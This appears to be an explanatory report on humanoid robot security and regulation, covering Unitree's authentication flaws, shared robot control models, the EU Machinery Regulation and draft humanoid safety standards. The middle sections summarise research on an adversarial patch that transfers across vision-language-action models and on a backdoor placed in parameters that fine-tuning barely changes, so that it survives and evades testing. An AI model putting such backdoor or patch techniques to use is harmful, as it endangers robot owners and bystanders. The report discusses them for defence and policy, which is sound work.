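Sources disagree about whether Unitree has fixed the 2025 flaw. Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German research institute, tested a G1 delivered in May 2025 and found a critical Bluetooth flaw that allowed complete remote control. The institute says the flaw has since been fixed. But the September 2026 Tech Times report says that independent researchers had not documented a public patch and that robots on sale still used the old authentication design.

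Laflamme's work supports Fraunhofer at least for the G1 EDU, because his attack had to obtain a particular robot's key from the cloud, a step he wouldn't have needed if one key opened every robot. There is also a hint for the Go2, because a software change by the developer mihai-chiorean adds support for a separate key per robot from firmware version 1.1.15. That change concerns a different connection, so it doesn't show that Unitree repaired the Bluetooth setup. There is no comparable evidence either way for the H1 and B2.

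Unitree handled the newer flaw much better. It added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him $6,700 in rewards. He praised its security team for responding quickly. On 1 September Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this himself.

Robots are generally slow to get confirmed repairs. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a database of publicly known weaknesses in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific entries (49.8%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have been fixed without an announcement, but an owner who can't find out whether a fix exists has to assume the robot is still vulnerable.

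### One model in robots of different makes

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into robot movements. Developers first train a base model on many recordings of robots at work. A manufacturer or owner then usually *fine-tunes* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own robot and tasks.

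The same model can drive different bodies because it doesn't have to control every motor directly. For a robot arm, it may output seven numbers several times a second: three for how far the hand should move, three for how it should turn and one for opening or closing the gripper. The arm's own software works out which joints to move, so two arms with different joints can follow the same output. For more complicated bodies, developers can add small networks specific to each body. One before the shared model translates the robot's joint positions into a common form, and one after it translates the model's output into motor commands.

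NVIDIA's GR00T is an example of a shared robot model. NVIDIA tested the first version on a humanoid from Fourier, another Chinese manufacturer. Humanoid Guide reports that NVIDIA has since chosen Unitree hardware for its GR00T reference platform and that developers can download a version of the software for Unitree's G1.

Suppose ten manufacturers each sell 500 robots that use the same base model. A fault in one manufacturer's own software can affect at most 500 robots, while a fault in the base model can affect all 5,000. Recalling only the make in which the fault was first noticed would repair a tenth of them. The class at risk is every robot that uses the model, whatever its body, and finding those robots requires a record of which base model and version each one uses. Airlines could find the aircraft with the suspect A320 software in a day because they had such records.

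Models with different names may also share parts, since many VLA developers start from the same few image-recognition networks. Language models from different developers already tend to make the same mistakes, and shared components are one more reason robot models may do the same.

### A picture that disrupts several models

One way to look for shared weaknesses is to design a disturbance against one model and try it on others. One such disturbance is an *adversarial patch*, a printed picture that causes a neural network to make mistakes when it appears in a camera's view. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier patches against VLA models were fitted so closely to one model that they failed on others whose inner workings the attacker didn't know.

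Lu and colleagues designed a single visual patch to disturb the internal features that different models use to represent an image, rather than one model's final output. They tested it on other architectures, on fine-tuned models, in simulation and on physical robots, and they report that it transferred consistently across models, tasks and viewpoints. Separate keys and signed updates would not stop such a patch, because the attacker only has to place it where the robot will look.

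The failure of the earlier patches also suggests that models differ enough for a carelessly designed disturbance to defeat only one of them, and that an attacker has to deliberately target what they share. Accidental disturbances, such as an unusual reflection, don't target anything, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would defeat several models at once.

### A planted fault that survives further training

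A *backdoor* is a fault that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular object in view, and then does what the attacker wants. One might expect fine-tuning to erase a backdoor, since it changes the model's parameters using the owner's examples, which never include the trigger.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested this with a backdoor in the base model, planted before distribution. The researchers first found out which parts of a model hardly change during fine-tuning, then put the backdoor only in those parts. After that they fine-tuned the model on clean data, as an unsuspecting owner would, and measured how often the trigger still worked. They compared the results with BadVLA, an earlier method:

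| Success rate of the attack after clean fine-tuning | New method | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated tasks) | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| SimplerEnv (simulated tasks) | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Real-world robot tasks | 79.8% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning removed much of the older backdoor's effect but little of the new one's. The attack worked less often on real-world tasks, which suggests that physical conditions weaken it somewhat, but a trigger that works four times out of five is still dangerous if thousands of robots respond to it.

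An owner would be unlikely to notice the backdoor in ordinary use. The infected models completed 95.0% of tasks when the trigger was absent, compared with 96.4% for normal models. A tester would need about 2,600 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with 95% confidence. Even then, the result wouldn't prove that anyone had planted a fault, because two models without backdoors can easily differ by more.

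Comparing hashes wouldn't find the backdoor either. If somebody plants it before the model's release, the official copy contains it too, just as Volkswagen's reference software contained the cheating code. Fine-tuning also gives each owner's model its own hash, so a mismatch no longer means somebody has tampered with it.

This attack requires access to the base model before distribution, which few outsiders have. But an accidental mistake in the original training data could also sit in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. The experiment makes that plausible but doesn't measure it, since the researchers deliberately put their fault where it would survive fine-tuning. A runtime monitor that doesn't use the learned model could limit the harm in both cases.

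### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. A central feature of the regulation, according to Mahler (2024) in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, is how it treats robot autonomy and systems whose behaviour continues to develop.

A manufacturer must show that its machine meets the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For most machines, it can do the assessment itself. This is much less demanding than type approval.

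An outside body must help assess six categories of machinery. The European Parliament's summary includes vehicle lifts, the guards on removable drive shafts, and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The same rule applies to machines that contain such safety systems, but only to those systems. A humanoid that uses a VLA to pick up boxes and a conventional circuit for its emergency stop would probably not qualify, so no outsider would have to examine the VLA. That is reasonable if the conventional circuit can prevent every serious accident. People could also disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

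The regulation addresses attacks like those on Unitree's robots. *EU Machinery Regulation Compliance*, a guide from the consultancy Product Compliance Institute, cites two requirements that protect control systems from corruption and outside interference. Connecting another device must not create a hazardous situation, and control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. A robot that accepts the same secret key as every other unit would have difficulty meeting that standard. But the regulation doesn't prescribe separate keys, and a manufacturer that assesses its own robot could use a shared key and still sign the declaration.

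Changes after the sale can restart the process. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the regulation now defines a "substantial modification", and that those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. Broadly, the term covers a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need extra protection. An owner who fine-tunes a robot's model for heavier or faster work might therefore take on the manufacturer's duties, but would struggle to assess faults inherited from a base model that somebody else trained.

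The United States has restricted Unitree for other reasons. According to Humanoid Guide, the Federal Communications Commission put the company on a national security list in July 2026, after the Pentagon had linked it to Chinese military technology. The EU has no comparable restriction.

### Safety standards for humanoids

The regulation sets general requirements, while a technical standard gives manufacturers specific tests and limits. No finished international standard covers humanoids in factories. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

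The International Organization for Standardization is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft, and Fraunhofer IPA doesn't expect the standard until 2028. Europe plans to adopt it, according to the German standards body DIN. Manufacturers will therefore have to meet the new EU regulation without a dedicated humanoid standard for about a year or more.

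Balance is the main technical difficulty in shutting these robots down. An emergency stop can usually cut the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor, but ISO says the robots in its draft could become unstable without power. A humanoid that switches off may fall on somebody. If a manufacturer discovered a dangerous fault and shut down its whole fleet by radio, every standing robot could fall at once. The manufacturer would need a command that makes the robots sit or kneel first, and that command would have to work even if the fault was in the controller that keeps them upright.

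The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover home robots or robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. Home robots fall under ISO 13482, which ISO is now updating after 12 years. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. The update also has no enforcement mechanism, though standards normally leave enforcement to governments. The lack of limits is more serious because it leaves buyers with no common basis for comparing robots.

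Fraunhofer's test of the G1 shows why limits matter. The institute used force sensors designed for industrial robots that work beside people, and measured collision forces of more than 500 newtons, far above the pain thresholds in the existing standard. The G1 it tested ran firmware version 1.04, so robots with later versions may behave differently.

China may be ahead on standards for humanoid robots. *Standards and Regulations*, from the trade website Robot Today, claims that China is the only country with a complete national standard for them. It also says that the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence, while North American rules certify the workspace where the robot is installed. A workspace inspection can catch a badly placed fence or a blocked exit, but it is unlikely to find a fault in a model that the robot shares with thousands of others.
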